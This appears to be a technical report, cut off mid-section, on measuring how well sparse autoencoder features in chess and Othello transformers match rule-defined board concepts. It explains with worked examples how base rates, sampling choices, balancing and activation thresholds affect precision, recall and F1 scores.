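# Thresholds, base rates and class imbalance when scoring interpretability features against board-game rules

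## What is scored when a feature is compared with a board rule

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one to break them into parts, called features, that a person might be able to name. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into components that people can understand. On any given input, a feature's activation is zero when the feature plays no role and positive when it does.

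It is hard to work out what a feature stands for. With a language model, a researcher typically reads the texts that activate the feature most and guesses, with no answer key to check the guess against. With chess and Othello models, the rules of the game determine whether a statement such as "the player to move is in check" is true of a position, so a program can label every position exactly. A researcher can then treat the feature as a detector for check, run it on several thousand positions, and count how often it agrees with the rules. Most disagreements about which feature matches which concept come from differences in how researchers do this counting.

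### Features and board concepts

An SAE takes in a vector x of activations and rebuilds it approximately as a weighted sum:

x ≈ f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ + b

Each dᵢ is a fixed unit vector, fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 is the activation of feature i on this input, and b is a constant offset. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and, in the standard version, penalises large activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, so only a few of the dictionary's thousands of features are active at once. The SAE gets no chess labels, so if a feature fires exactly when the king is in check, it was not explicitly trained to do so.

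A concept, by contrast, is something a person supplies. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, makes the same distinction and defines concepts by descriptions in ordinary language. In a board game, a program can replace the description. A board concept is a function that takes a position and returns 1 or 0. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, call such a function a board state property.

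Three board concepts will recur. To test for "knight on f3", a program looks at one square (column f, third row). To test for check, it has to determine whether any enemy piece attacks the king. A pin exists when a piece cannot move without exposing the king behind it to capture, so the program has to trace lines across the board, and a pin anywhere on the board counts. These tests take little programming. The Python library python-chess has functions that test for check and for a piece pinned to its king, list the legal moves in a position, and test whether an en passant capture is legal. The evaluator still has to define the concept. The library's pin test applies to one square and one colour at a time, so the evaluator must decide whether "there is a pin" covers the mover's pieces, the opponent's, or both.

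### The test bed

The terms and many of the tools come from Karvonen and colleagues, who used two existing GPT-style transformers with the same architecture (8 layers, 8 attention heads and 512-dimensional activations). Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the Othello model on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Adam Karvonen trained the chess model on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The training data for both models contained only game transcripts, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" for chess, and no board states.

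Both models probably represent the board internally. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which is hard to do without keeping track of the pieces. Earlier work also recovered the position from both models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations using the correct labels. So when an SAE has no feature for some piece on some square, the cause is more likely to be the SAE than the model. This argument is weaker for a concept like a pin, where the probes do much worse.

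Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer. The residual stream is the running vector to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. The SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 features. For chess there were two sets of concepts. The first covers each of the twelve kinds of piece, counting colours separately, on each of the 64 squares, for a total of 768 concepts. The second covers strategy. A dozen of its concepts are single ones, including check, pin, fork, castling rights and the bishop pair. The rest form two families with one concept per square, for the squares the opponent threatens and the squares the player can legally move to. Othello had 128 disc-on-square concepts and no strategic ones, because that model had learned random play.

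The researchers picked the strategic list by judgement, with help from earlier interpretability work on the chess program AlphaZero, and they acknowledge that their metrics are sensitive to what they chose to include. A feature that tracks something sensible but absent from the list will appear to match nothing.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) uses the Othello part of the test bed to compare eight kinds of SAE. Karvonen and colleagues released five of the eight dictionaries in its main comparison. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a different model, Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. It defines 172 yes/no chess concepts, each with a label that follows from the position alone.

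### The two-by-two table

To compare a feature with a concept, an evaluator first needs a threshold, the activation above which the feature counts as firing. Each position then falls into one of four groups, because the feature either fires or does not fire and the concept is either true or false. Here is an invented example with 1,000 positions and the concept "the player to move is in check".

| Invented counts | Check is true | Check is false | Total |
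|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 40 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) | 60 |
| Feature silent | 10 (false negatives) | 930 (true negatives) | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Six quantities come out of it.

| Quantity | Definition | Value in the invented table |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all positions in which the concept is true | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Firing rate | Share of all positions on which the feature fires | 60 / 1,000 = 6% |
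| Precision | Of the positions where the feature fires, the share in which the concept is true | 40 / 60 ≈ 0.67 |
| Recall | Of the positions where the concept is true, the share on which the feature fires | 40 / 50 = 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | Of the positions where the concept is false, the share on which the feature fires | 20 / 950 ≈ 0.02 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 80 / 110 ≈ 0.73 |

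The 20 false alarms are about 2% of the 950 positions without check, which is the false-positive rate. They are also a third of the 60 positions on which the feature fired, so precision is only two thirds. The feature looks much better on the first measure because check is rare in this sample, and the difference between the two shares can be even larger for rarer concepts.

The base rate and the firing rate also tie precision and recall to each other. The 40 positions in the top left box are recall times base rate (0.80 × 5% = 4% of the sample), and they are also precision times firing rate (0.67 × 6%, the same 4%). So

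precision × firing rate = recall × base rate

and a feature that fires more often than its concept is true must have lower precision than recall. A feature that fires less often than its concept is true has the opposite profile. This is arithmetic and holds for any feature whatever, including one that has nothing to do with the concept.

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In counts, it is twice the true positives divided by the number of firings plus the number of positions where the concept holds, here 80 / (60 + 50). Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it is low when either precision or recall is low. A feature with precision 1 and recall 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.55. Precision, recall and F1 all ignore the 930 true negatives, so adding a thousand more positions where the feature does not fire and nobody is in check would change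 none of them. The best single feature that Karvonen and colleagues found for check had an F1 of 1.00, and the best one for a pin had 0.33.

Precision and recall can also differ widely in real features. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that plays at grandmaster level even without search. Their features come from close relatives of the SAE that imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. They hand-wrote a rule for each of a selection of features and measured the feature's precision and recall against it. One feature for an enemy knight scored 100% on both. Another, which they interpret as marking squares of the same colour as the player's own king's square, had a precision of 100% and a recall of 8.6%, so it fired only on squares of the right colour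 but on fewer than one in ten of them. A third, for squares where the enemy queen threatens mate in one, had a precision of 67.0% and a recall of 10.0%.

Lin and colleagues put the low recalls down to feature splitting, in which several narrow features divide up a concept that the hand-written rule treats as one. That is plausible, though a low recall by itself cannot distinguish a narrow feature from one that merely overlaps with the concept. The precisions need some care as well. Half of the squares on any chessboard share the colour of the king's square, so a feature that fired on squares at random would already have a precision of about 50% for the second rule. Squares where a queen threatens mate are presumably far scarcer, and for them 67% may be the more impressive of the two figures. (That comparison is an inference from the rules of chess, not a result of the paper.)

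### The same names the other way round

Precision and recall depend on which side is the truth and which is the prediction. The tables above treat the concept as the truth and the feature as the prediction, but some papers do the reverse.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compare 18 ways of scoring a proposed explanation of a neuron or an SAE feature. They treat the activation as the truth and the concept as the prediction. They call this framing simulation, because a good explanation should let somebody predict when the neuron will fire. They call the reverse framing, used above, classification. They describe the choice between the two as arbitrary and warn that it has led related papers to define precision in conflicting ways. Switching framings swaps false positives with false negatives, and therefore precision with recall, but leaves true positives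 and true negatives unchanged.

In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pets" neuron is active on the first three. They give the explanation "dog" a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 1. If the concept is treated as the truth, these values swap. Precision is 0.67 because two of the three pictures that activate the neuron show dogs, and recall is 1 because the neuron is active on both dog pictures. The values for the explanation "animal" also swap, from recall 1 and precision 0.5 in their terms to precision 1 and recall 0.5.

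The switch matters when someone applies one study's conclusion to another. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that recall alone cannot distinguish a correct explanation from one that is too generic, such as "animal" for a pets neuron. In a chess study that treats the concept as the truth, their warning applies to precision, because that study's precision is the quantity they call recall. F1 is symmetric, so the switch does not change it. The switch does change AUROC, a score that compares activations across positions without fixing a threshold. Their paper calls the version that treats the concept as the truth "Inverse AUC".

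From here on, this report treats the label computed from the rules as the truth and the feature as the detector, whatever names a cited paper uses. Karvonen and colleagues define their scores the same way. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies agents in another rule-based game, computes recall over the decisions for which the concept's label is positive. It counts a decision as caught if at least one of a selected group of features fires, so its recall measures the group rather than any single feature.

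### Five choices, in order

The four counts in the table depend on two choices by the evaluator. The first is the sample, which includes the games, the moments within each game, and what counts as one case. Karvonen and colleagues count positions, whereas Lin and colleagues count single squares, because Leela Chess Zero processes the board as 64 separate tokens. The two methods give different base rates for what sounds like the same concept. The second choice is the threshold, which Karvonen and colleagues set as a fraction of the feature's highest recorded activation. Raising it can only move positions from the upper row of the table to the lower one. In the invented example, a higher threshold might remove 15 of the 20 false alarms and 10 of the 40 correct firings. Precision would then rise to 30/35, or 0.86, and recall would fall to 0.60.

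The score then reduces the four counts to one number. In that example, precision is higher at the stricter threshold and recall is higher at the looser one. The two F1 scores, 0.71 and 0.73, are close enough that a slightly different sample could reverse their order.

The fourth choice is the matching rule, which determines when a feature or group of features counts as a match for the concept. Karvonen and colleagues use two such rules. Their coverage score takes the single feature with the best F1 for each concept, and their board reconstruction score pools all the features that predict some concept with a precision of at least 0.95. A feature with perfect precision and a recall of 0.05 has an F1 of only about 0.1, so it adds little or nothing to the coverage score, but it is still useful for board reconstruction.

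Controls come last because what they must rule out depends on the earlier steps. A dictionary of 8,192 features and a list of 768 concepts make about 6.3 million two-by-two tables at a single threshold, and an evaluator who keeps the best feature for each concept is choosing from 8,192 candidates. Some of the chosen features will score well by luck, or because a concept correlates with something as simple as the move number. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs on a copy of the model with random weights, which has learned nothing about chess, and scored those SAEs the same way.

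## Labelling the positions, and what a concept's base rate does to its scores

Check is rare in chess, and having a queen is common, at least until the endgame. But the base rate behind a precision or F1 score also depends on how the evaluator writes the rule, at which points they read the model, and which games they pick. Two people studying the same feature in the same model can start from base rates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

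### The strictness of the rule

A fork is an attack by one piece on two or more enemy pieces at once. Karvonen and colleagues have one fork concept, which is true when the player to move has a fork on the opponent's major pieces. Jiao and colleagues have seven, split by which piece is forking and whose piece it is. Their pawn fork requires an unpinned pawn that attacks at least two pieces worth more than a pawn, while their knight fork counts only rooks, queens and kings as targets. They similarly split pins into ten concepts, while Karvonen and colleagues have one.

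If a broad concept is true exactly when at least one of several narrow concepts is true, its base rate is at least that of the most common narrow concept and at most the sum of all their base rates. The following made-up example shows how this affects the scores of two features in a sample of 10,000 positions, of which 400 contain a fork and 100 contain a knight fork.

| Invented features | Scored against "any fork" (base rate 4%) | Scored against "knight fork" (base rate 1%) |
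|---|---|---|
| Fires on the 100 knight forks only | precision 1.00, recall 0.25, F1 0.40 | precision 1.00, recall 1.00, F1 1.00 |
| Fires on all 400 forks | precision 1.00, recall 1.00, F1 1.00 | precision 0.25, recall 1.00, F1 0.40 |

Both features are perfect detectors of something. Which of them looks poor depends on the rule.

Widening a rule can only add positions where it holds, so if the feature and its threshold stay the same, precision stays the same or rises. Recall can rise or fall, because there are more correct firings but also more positions to find. Lin and colleagues use a wide rule that marks squares where an enemy rook or queen threatens to give check, including squares that the piece needs two moves to reach, with up to two other pieces in the way. One feature has a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 39.5% against this rule. If they had required a clear line, the rule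 would have covered fewer squares, and the precision could not have been higher. Jiao and colleagues also had to choose how wide to make their "king danger" concept, which requires at least five attacked squares next to the king. Requiring four would also have been defensible and would have given a higher base rate.

The rules of chess can also make a concept much rarer for one player than for the other. When it is White's move, Black's king cannot be under attack, because Black may not end a turn with the king in check. A fork by the player to move therefore never includes the enemy king, and the best-known knight fork, on king and queen, can only count as a fork by the opponent. Jiao and colleagues count only queens and kings as targets of a rook fork, so the player to move would have to attack two enemy queens. This is probably why they define the rook fork for the opponent alone.

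### The tokens the evaluator reads

Karvonen and colleagues use a chess model that reads a game one character at a time, so activations could be recorded at any of the three characters in a move such as "Nf3". They record only at the full stop after each move number, just before White moves. This keeps the player to move constant, which matters because earlier linear probes could distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" but not "white piece" from "black piece". Some characters also carry little information about the board, and in the middle of "Nf3" it is unclear what the position is.

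As a result, "the player to move is in check" always means that White is in check, and positions with Black to move are not counted. This also makes some different rules equivalent. Karvonen and colleagues show a feature that fires for a knight on e7 when White is to move and for a knight on e2 when Black is. They suggest that it may represent an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back row. At the full stops, that rule and the simpler "black knight on e7" always give the same label, so no score could distinguish between them.

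Many features are also tied to one part of the notation. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg looked at one of the chess SAEs with 4,096 features, about 3,900 of which were in use. They sorted the characters of 100 games into seven categories, including the full stop, the column letter and the "x" that marks a capture, and counted a feature as active when it exceeded 20% of its maximum activation. Almost half of the features each belonged to a single category. This was a five-day project, and they warn that there may be bugs.

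A feature that fires only after an "x" never fires at a full stop, so in a sample of full stops it matches no concept, whatever it represents. A feature that fires only at full stops can have low recall when the evaluator scores every character. In an invented example, White is in check in 50 of 1,000 positions, and a feature fires at the full stop in 45 of those 50 and nowhere else. Its recall at the full stops is 0.90. If the evaluator instead scores five characters per position and gives each the position's label, check is true at 250 characters and the feature still fires at 45, so recall falls to 0.18 even though the base rate is still 5%.

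For Leela Chess Zero, Lin and colleagues score squares instead of positions, and labels on squares can have very different base rates from labels on positions. A player starts with two knights, so an enemy knight stands on about 3% of the squares at the start of the game, and usually on fewer later. The label "the opponent has a knight" is true of every starting position and of most positions for a long time afterwards. Early in the game, a feature that fired at random would have a precision of about 3% for the label on squares and nearly 100% for the label on positions.

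Squares on the same board are also far from independent. Two of the rules that Lin and colleagues test concern how good the whole position is for the player, so each rule gives all 64 squares of a board the same label. The researchers capped their analysis at 1,000 activations per feature. If a feature fires on half the squares of a board, those activations could come from about 30 positions, and the effective sample would be much smaller than 1,000.

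### The games and the phase of the game

Many concepts become more or less common as a game goes on. An Othello game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so after t moves exactly 60 − t of the 64 squares are blank. That is 78% of the board after 10 moves, 41% after 34 and 16% after 50. The concept "this square is blank" therefore has a different base rate in two samples unless they have the same mix of early and late positions.

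In one experiment, Cao and colleagues follow how the Othello model's representation of the board changes when a move flips a single disc. They call the move number the strongest nuisance variable in this experiment, so they took 40 examples at each move number from 10 to 34. They had to collect 4,000 examples to fill this quota of 1,000. A quota makes samples comparable with one another, but their base rates no longer describe whole games.

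Chess samples differ in the same way. For their SAEs, Jiao and colleagues left out the first ten plies of every game (five moves by each side) and all moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Players will have castling rights or both bishops less often in these positions than in a sample that includes the opening moves. The more than one million positions they use to study blunders are a more extreme selection, and base rates from them can't be used to estimate those in ordinary games. In 93.6% of these positions, the board contains at least one of their 172 concepts that the model fails to handle when it imitates a weak player but handles when it imitates a strong one.

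Even a file of random games can be lopsided. Cao and colleagues took their Othello games from a file that is sorted and cut off at 45 megabytes. One of the four possible first moves opens 10.8% of the games in the file, although the board's symmetry requires 25%. All the games are legal, but the imbalance can skew figures for individual squares. Drawing again with a new random seed does not fix this, because the shuffling only reaches the first one or two per cent of the file, and Cao and colleagues say that a different seed is not a replication.

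### From base rate to precision

Let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, and take N positions. The concept is true in bN of them, and the feature fires on a share R of these, which gives bRN correct firings. The concept is false in the other (1 − b)N, and the feature fires on a share F of these, which gives (1 − b)FN false alarms. In the ratio that gives precision, N cancels:

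precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

The next table applies the formula to a feature with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. The last column gives the false-positive rate the feature would need for a precision of 0.95 at the same recall.

| Base rate | Correct firings per 100,000 positions | False alarms per 100,000 positions | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate needed for precision 0.95 |
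|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1 in 21 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1 in 190 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1 in 2,090 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1 in 21,090 |

Recall and the false-positive rate are the same in every row. Precision falls from 0.99 to 0.08 only because the concept is present in fewer positions and absent from more.

In terms of odds, the formula becomes a simple product:

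precision / (1 − precision) = b / (1 − b) × R / F

R/F is how many times more often the feature fires when the concept is true than when it is false. Here it is 90, so false alarms outnumber correct firings when the concept's base rate is below 1 in 91. For a precision of 0.95, the left side has to be 0.95/0.05 = 19. At a base rate of 0.1%, b/(1 − b) is 1/999, so R/F has to be 19 × 999 = 18,981. With a recall of 0.90, that requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 21,000.

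This matters for any evaluator who looks for features with a precision of at least 0.95, as Karvonen and colleagues do with a set of 1,000 games. If we assume 40 full stops per game for illustration, the set has 40,000 positions, and a concept with a base rate of 0.1% is true in 40 of them. A feature that finds 36 of those 40 has a precision of 0.97 (36/37) with one false alarm and 0.947 (36/38) with two, so a single position can decide whether it meets the threshold.

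Rare concepts can still have excellent detectors. In their slides, Karvonen and colleagues report a best F1 of 0.99 for a white pawn on b6 and 0.23 for a black queen on h7. Both are probably uncommon in human games. If the pawn is indeed rare, its feature must almost never fire when the pawn is absent.

Cao and colleagues have a detector with published error rates that shows how steep the fall can be. It flags illegal Othello moves by measuring how far the model's activations travel from one move to the next. At the threshold they chose, it catches 65.8% of the illegal moves that they planted in games and wrongly flags 31.7% of legal moves. When Cao and colleagues let the model play by itself, 885 of 1,000 games stayed legal throughout, which works out at a first illegal move about once in 500 positions. If the detector did equally well on those moves, only about 1 alarm in 240 would be correct.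 (The last figure is an inference from theirs, and the model's own illegal moves may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones.)

All of these calculations hold the false-positive rate fixed while the concept gets rarer. Whether that is realistic depends on what causes the false positives. In a simulation by Oikarinen and colleagues, the false-positive rate instead falls as the concept gets rarer. They start with an ideal neuron that is active exactly where the concept's label is present, then remove half of the labels. With the concept as the truth, precision falls from 1 to 0.5 whether the neuron is active on half of the inputs or on 1 in 10,000. (In their framing, this is recall.) Half of the neuron's activations are now false positives in either case, so false positives become rarer along with the concept. When the neuron is active on 1 input in 10,000, its false-positive rate is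 about 1 in 20,000.

Real features probably produce both kinds of false alarm. Stray firings on unrelated positions keep the false-positive rate roughly constant, so precision falls sharply when the concept is rare. Near misses, such as a knight-check feature firing on some bishop checks, tend to become rarer when checks do, so they reduce precision less. An evaluator can tell which kind is more common by reading a few dozen false alarms.

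### What a common concept scores for nothing

A detector that fires on every position has a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1. Its precision is therefore b, and

F1 of the always-on baseline = 2b / (1 + b)

An always-on feature has an F1 of 0.02 for a concept with a base rate of 1%, 0.18 at 10%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%. A feature that fires independently of the concept can't be expected to score higher. If it fires on a share r of all positions, it fires on the same share of positions with and without the concept. Its precision is therefore still the base rate b, and its F1 is 2br / (b + r), which grows with r and reaches the always-on value when r is 1. A cut-off on precision doesn't solve this problem either, because a feature that fires at random has an expected precision of 0.95 for a concept that is true in 95% of positions.

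Negating a concept can move it from one end of this scale to the other, even though the concept and its negation contain the same information. If White is in check in 5% of positions, the always-on baseline is 0.10 for "White is in check" and 0.97 for "White is not in check".

Of the two Othello papers, Karvonen and colleagues' leaves out blank squares, while Cao and colleagues' scores three properties for each square (mine, theirs and blank), 192 in all. Averaged over moves 1 to 59 of a full game, a square is blank 47% of the time and holds a disc of a given colour about 27% of the time. At these rates, an always-on detector has an F1 of 0.64 for a blank square and 0.42 for a disc. (Averaging F1 over individual squares would give slightly lower values, since the F1 at base rate b is 2b/(1 + b), which flattens as b grows.) An always-on detector therefore scores higher on the blank-square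 concepts, which make up a third of the longer list, so coverage, which averages the best F1 per concept, is not comparable between the two lists.

### Trained and random-weight models compared

The first two columns of figures below come from Karvonen and colleagues, for SAEs on the trained chess model and on its random-weight copy. The last column is the base rate at which an always-on detector would match the random-weight score, calculated from that score as b = F1 / (2 − F1).

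| Concept (for the player to move) | Best F1, trained model | Best F1, random weights | Base rate at which always-on gives the random-weight F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 7% |
| Has a legal en passant capture | 0.90 | 0.06 | 3% |
| Can capture the queen | 0.48 | 0.09 | 5% |
| Has a fork | 0.38 | 0.07 | 4% |
| Pin on the board | 0.33 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 35% |
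| Has ambiguous moves | 0.57 | 0.52 | 35% |
| Has castling rights | 0.82 | 0.65 | 48% |
| Has both bishops | 0.86 | 0.81 | 68% |
| Has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 87% |

(A move is ambiguous when two pieces of the same type can go to the same square, so that the notation has to say which one moved.)

Training accounts for nearly all of the score for check and en passant. For "can give check" it adds only 0.02, raising F1 from 0.52 in a network that has learned no chess to 0.54 in Karvonen and colleagues' trained model. The fork feature is therefore better evidence that the SAE has found something, although its F1 in the trained model is only 0.38. For pins, 0.25 of the 0.33 is available without any training. Training also adds little for "has a queen", 0.03, but the random-weight score was already within 0.07 of the maximum.

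Karvonen and colleagues attribute the high random-weight scores to correlations between board properties and the move number or patterns in the notation. For example, players usually still have their queens early in a game, and castling appears in the transcript as "0-0". A network with random weights still passes on some information about which characters are in its input and how many, and an SAE can detect that information.

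The always-on baseline is another possible explanation, and it seems the better one for "can give check" and "has ambiguous moves". It would require each concept to be true in at least about 35% of the positions with White to move. This is an inference, not a measured base rate, but other figures in the same tables support it. The linear probe on the random-weight model has an F1 of only 0.19 for "can give check" and 0.13 for "has ambiguous moves". A probe uses the whole activation vector and is trained on the correct labels, so it should beat any single SAE feature if there were much to detect. When it can detect nothing and the concept is true less than half of the time, it does best by predicting "no" nearly always, which brings its F1 close to zero. A feature that fires almost everywhere carries no more information about the concept than the probe's output does, but it scores 0.52.

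Board reconstruction, which uses only features with a precision of at least 0.95, supports the same conclusion. On the random-weight model, the reconstruction score is 0.03 for "can give check" and 0.00 for ambiguous moves, so the features behind the 0.52 were presumably imprecise. The score is 0.95 for "has a queen", 0.75 for castling rights and 0.74 for both bishops. The probes also do well on these three concepts, with F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.89. For these concepts, the random-weight network does seem to carry usable information, as Karvonen and colleagues' account implies, although a high base rate must also help.

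The baseline, which is the score a trivial always-on detector would get, can explain such scores only up to a point, because an SAE need not contain a feature that is always on. Training pushes features to be inactive on most inputs. On the Othello model with random weights, the best coverage that Karvonen and colleagues report is 0.27, while the disc counts above put the always-on baseline at roughly 0.4. These SAEs probably had no always-on feature, since one would have raised their coverage to about the baseline.

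An evaluator can find how common each concept is by counting its labels. Computing an F1 already requires those labels, so the evaluator can report the base rate and the always-on baseline beside every score without any extra labelling.

### When recall changes

Recall is computed only from positions where the concept is present, so at a fixed threshold it does not depend on the base rate. If an evaluator discards half of the positions without check, the recall of a check feature stays the same. Discarding a random half of the positions with check changes it only through sampling noise.

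What does change recall is a different mix of cases. If a concept has several kinds of case, with kind k making up a share wₖ of all cases and the feature catching a share Rₖ of that kind, then

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 features that the earlier evaluation had classed as perfect detectors of check, and found that several detect only certain kinds of check. One fires for checks by a knight, another for checks by a rook or queen from the side, and a third for checks by a rook or queen from above. A feature like this can be right every time it fires and still miss most checks.

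Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the knight feature catches 95% of knight checks and 5% of all others. Its recall for check is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23 in a sample where 20% of checks come from knights, and 0.50 in a sample where half do, even if the base rate of check is the same in both. In a set of endgames where most knights have been captured, this feature's recall would fall and that of the rook features might rise.

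The false-positive rate is likewise an average over the positions without the concept. Quiet opening positions are easy to tell from check, and positions with pieces massed around the king are presumably harder. Switching from whole games to middlegames only may therefore change b, R and F, and putting the new base rate into the formula with the old R and F would then give the wrong precision.

### Balanced samples and how to undo them

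When a concept is rare, an evaluator has few positive cases. A common remedy is to collect equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. Jiao and colleagues do this for the linear probes they train on their chess model. For each concept, they gather up to 5,000 positions of each kind, then cut the larger group to the size of the smaller. They also balance the positions they use to rank SAE features, but they rank by AUROC, which random balancing does not change on average.

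Precision, however, goes up. Balancing sets b to 50% whatever it was before, so the feature in the earlier table has a precision of 0.99 in a balanced sample even if the concept is true in only 1 position in 1,000. F1 rises along with it. Accuracy on balanced data is open to the same misreading. The probes of Jiao and colleagues have a mean test accuracy of about 96%. If the errors fell evenly on the two groups, this would mean a recall of 0.96 and a false-positive rate of 0.04, and for a concept with a natural base rate of 1% the precision would be about 0.20. (That is an illustration. The accuracy serves Jiao and colleagues to compare the same model at different skill settings, and for this purpose balanced data are fine.)

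The inflation is reversible. In a balanced sample the odds of precision are simply R/F. If P is the precision measured there and b is the natural base rate, then

natural precision = bP / (bP + (1 − b)(1 − P))

With b at 1%, a balanced precision of 0.99 becomes 0.50 and one of 0.999 becomes 0.91, so two features with nearly the same precision in the balanced sample can have very different precision in real games. The balanced precision in the earlier table was 0.989 before rounding, which converts to 0.48 rather than 0.50, so it is safer to start from the raw counts.

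The correction also cannot add information missing from the sample. Suppose a feature has a recall of 0.90 and no false alarms among 5,000 positions without the concept. Its balanced precision is 1.00, and the formula gives a natural precision of 1.00 too. But this sample only shows, with 95% confidence, that the false-positive rate is below about 3 in 5,000. With a base rate of 0.1%, the natural precision could be as low as 0.60. Positions without the concept are easy to collect, so for rare concepts it makes sense to keep far more of them than of positions with the concept, and to correct for the sample's actual proportions. The general correction multiplies the odds of the measured precision by the natural odds b/(1 − b) and divides by the same odds in the sample.

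The formula also assumes that each group is a random sample of its kind. If the evaluator deliberately fills the second group with near misses, F will be higher than in ordinary games, and changing the base rate will not correct it.

Balancing positions by whether the feature fires, instead of by whether the concept is true, inflates recall. A reader of Kutasov and Steinberg's post suggested giving a language model the positions on which a feature fires and asking it for a description. Kutasov and Steinberg replied that check is rare, so getting a good number of examples takes either a very large sample or extra weight on check. Many of their features fire only in check but miss many checks. If the language model saw all the positions where such a feature fired and an equal number of random positions where it did not, "is in check" would probably look like a great description, although the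 feature represents something narrower.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect is. Suppose the king is in check in 5% of positions, and a feature fires in a tenth of those and nowhere else, so it fires in 0.5% of all positions. A sample is made of 500 positions where the feature fires and 500 random ones where it is silent. All of the first 500 are checks, and so are about 23 of the second 500, because 4.5% of silent positions are checks. In this sample the feature has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 500/523 = 0.96 and an F1 of 0.98. In the full set of positions its recall is 0.10 and its F1 is 0.18. Mixing a feature's highest activations with random positions has a similar effect.

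The way back is the precision formula with the roles exchanged. Let f be the natural firing rate, P the precision and Q the share of silent positions in which the concept is true:

natural recall = fP / (fP + (1 − f)Q)

Here that is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.045), or 0.10. The estimate depends heavily on Q, which in this sample is based on about 23 checks among the silent positions. With 15 checks the estimate would have been 0.14, and with 31 it would have been 0.07.

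## Turning an activation into a yes or no

Precision, recall and F1 all depend on where the evaluator sets the threshold. The table shows an invented feature on 2,000 positions, and White is in check in 100 of them.

| Activation of the invented feature | Check is true | Check is false | Share in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 50 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Above 2, up to 4 | 25 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Above 0, up to 2 | 5 | 60 | 0.08 |
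| Exactly 0 | 20 | 1,828 | 0.01 |

Three possible cut-offs give three different detectors.

| Feature counts as firing when its activation is | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Above 2 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Above 4 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

An evaluator who wants the best F1 would choose a threshold of 2, and one who requires a precision of 0.95 would have to choose 4. Nobody sets thresholds by hand for thousands of features, so evaluators use a general rule.

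### Any activation above zero

The simplest rule counts feature i as firing whenever fᵢ(x) > 0. It has no setting to tune, and it fits the way an SAE works, because a feature at zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction. The same rule is used to compute L0, the usual measure of an SAE's sparsity, which is the average number of features active on an input.

The drawback is that a barely positive activation counts as much as a very strong one. In the invented example, 60 of the 72 false alarms come from the 65 weakest positive activations.

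"Above zero" is also a much looser standard in some SAEs than in others. A feature's average firing rate is L0 divided by the dictionary size. Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds of SAE, each with 8,192 features. At default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so the average feature fired on 0.4% of positions in the sparsest SAE and 22% in the densest. For their main comparison, they chose versions with an L0 near 219, or an average firing rate of about 2.7%.

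The rule needs more care when the units are ordinary neurons. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses the chess concepts to score the neurons of a chess model directly, without an SAE. The model, MoE-X, has several parallel subnetworks and runs only a few of them on each input. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which turns every negative value into zero. When the researchers replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother function that turns most negative values into small negative ones, the average number of non-zero activations rose from about 166 to about 4,091, nearly every neuron in use. With GELU, a "not zero" rule would therefore count almost all of those neurons as active, while an "above zero" rule would exclude the ones with negative values.

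### A fraction of the feature's maximum

Karvonen and colleagues count a feature as firing when

fᵢ(x) > t × fᵢᵐᵃˣ

where fᵢᵐᵃˣ is the highest activation recorded for feature i and t is a number from 0 to 1. At t = 0 this is the above-zero rule.

The main argument for this rule is that features have different scales. Cao and colleagues compare five SAEs trained on raw activations with three trained on rescaled ones, so an activation of 2 means different things in the two groups. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant multiplies its maximum by the same constant, so the feature still fires on the same positions. The standard sparsity penalty also makes activations too small, a side effect called shrinkage, and the rule cancels this out when the shrinkage is uniform. Karvonen and colleagues found that reconstructions had about 98% of the correct size in chess and about 80%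 in Othello.

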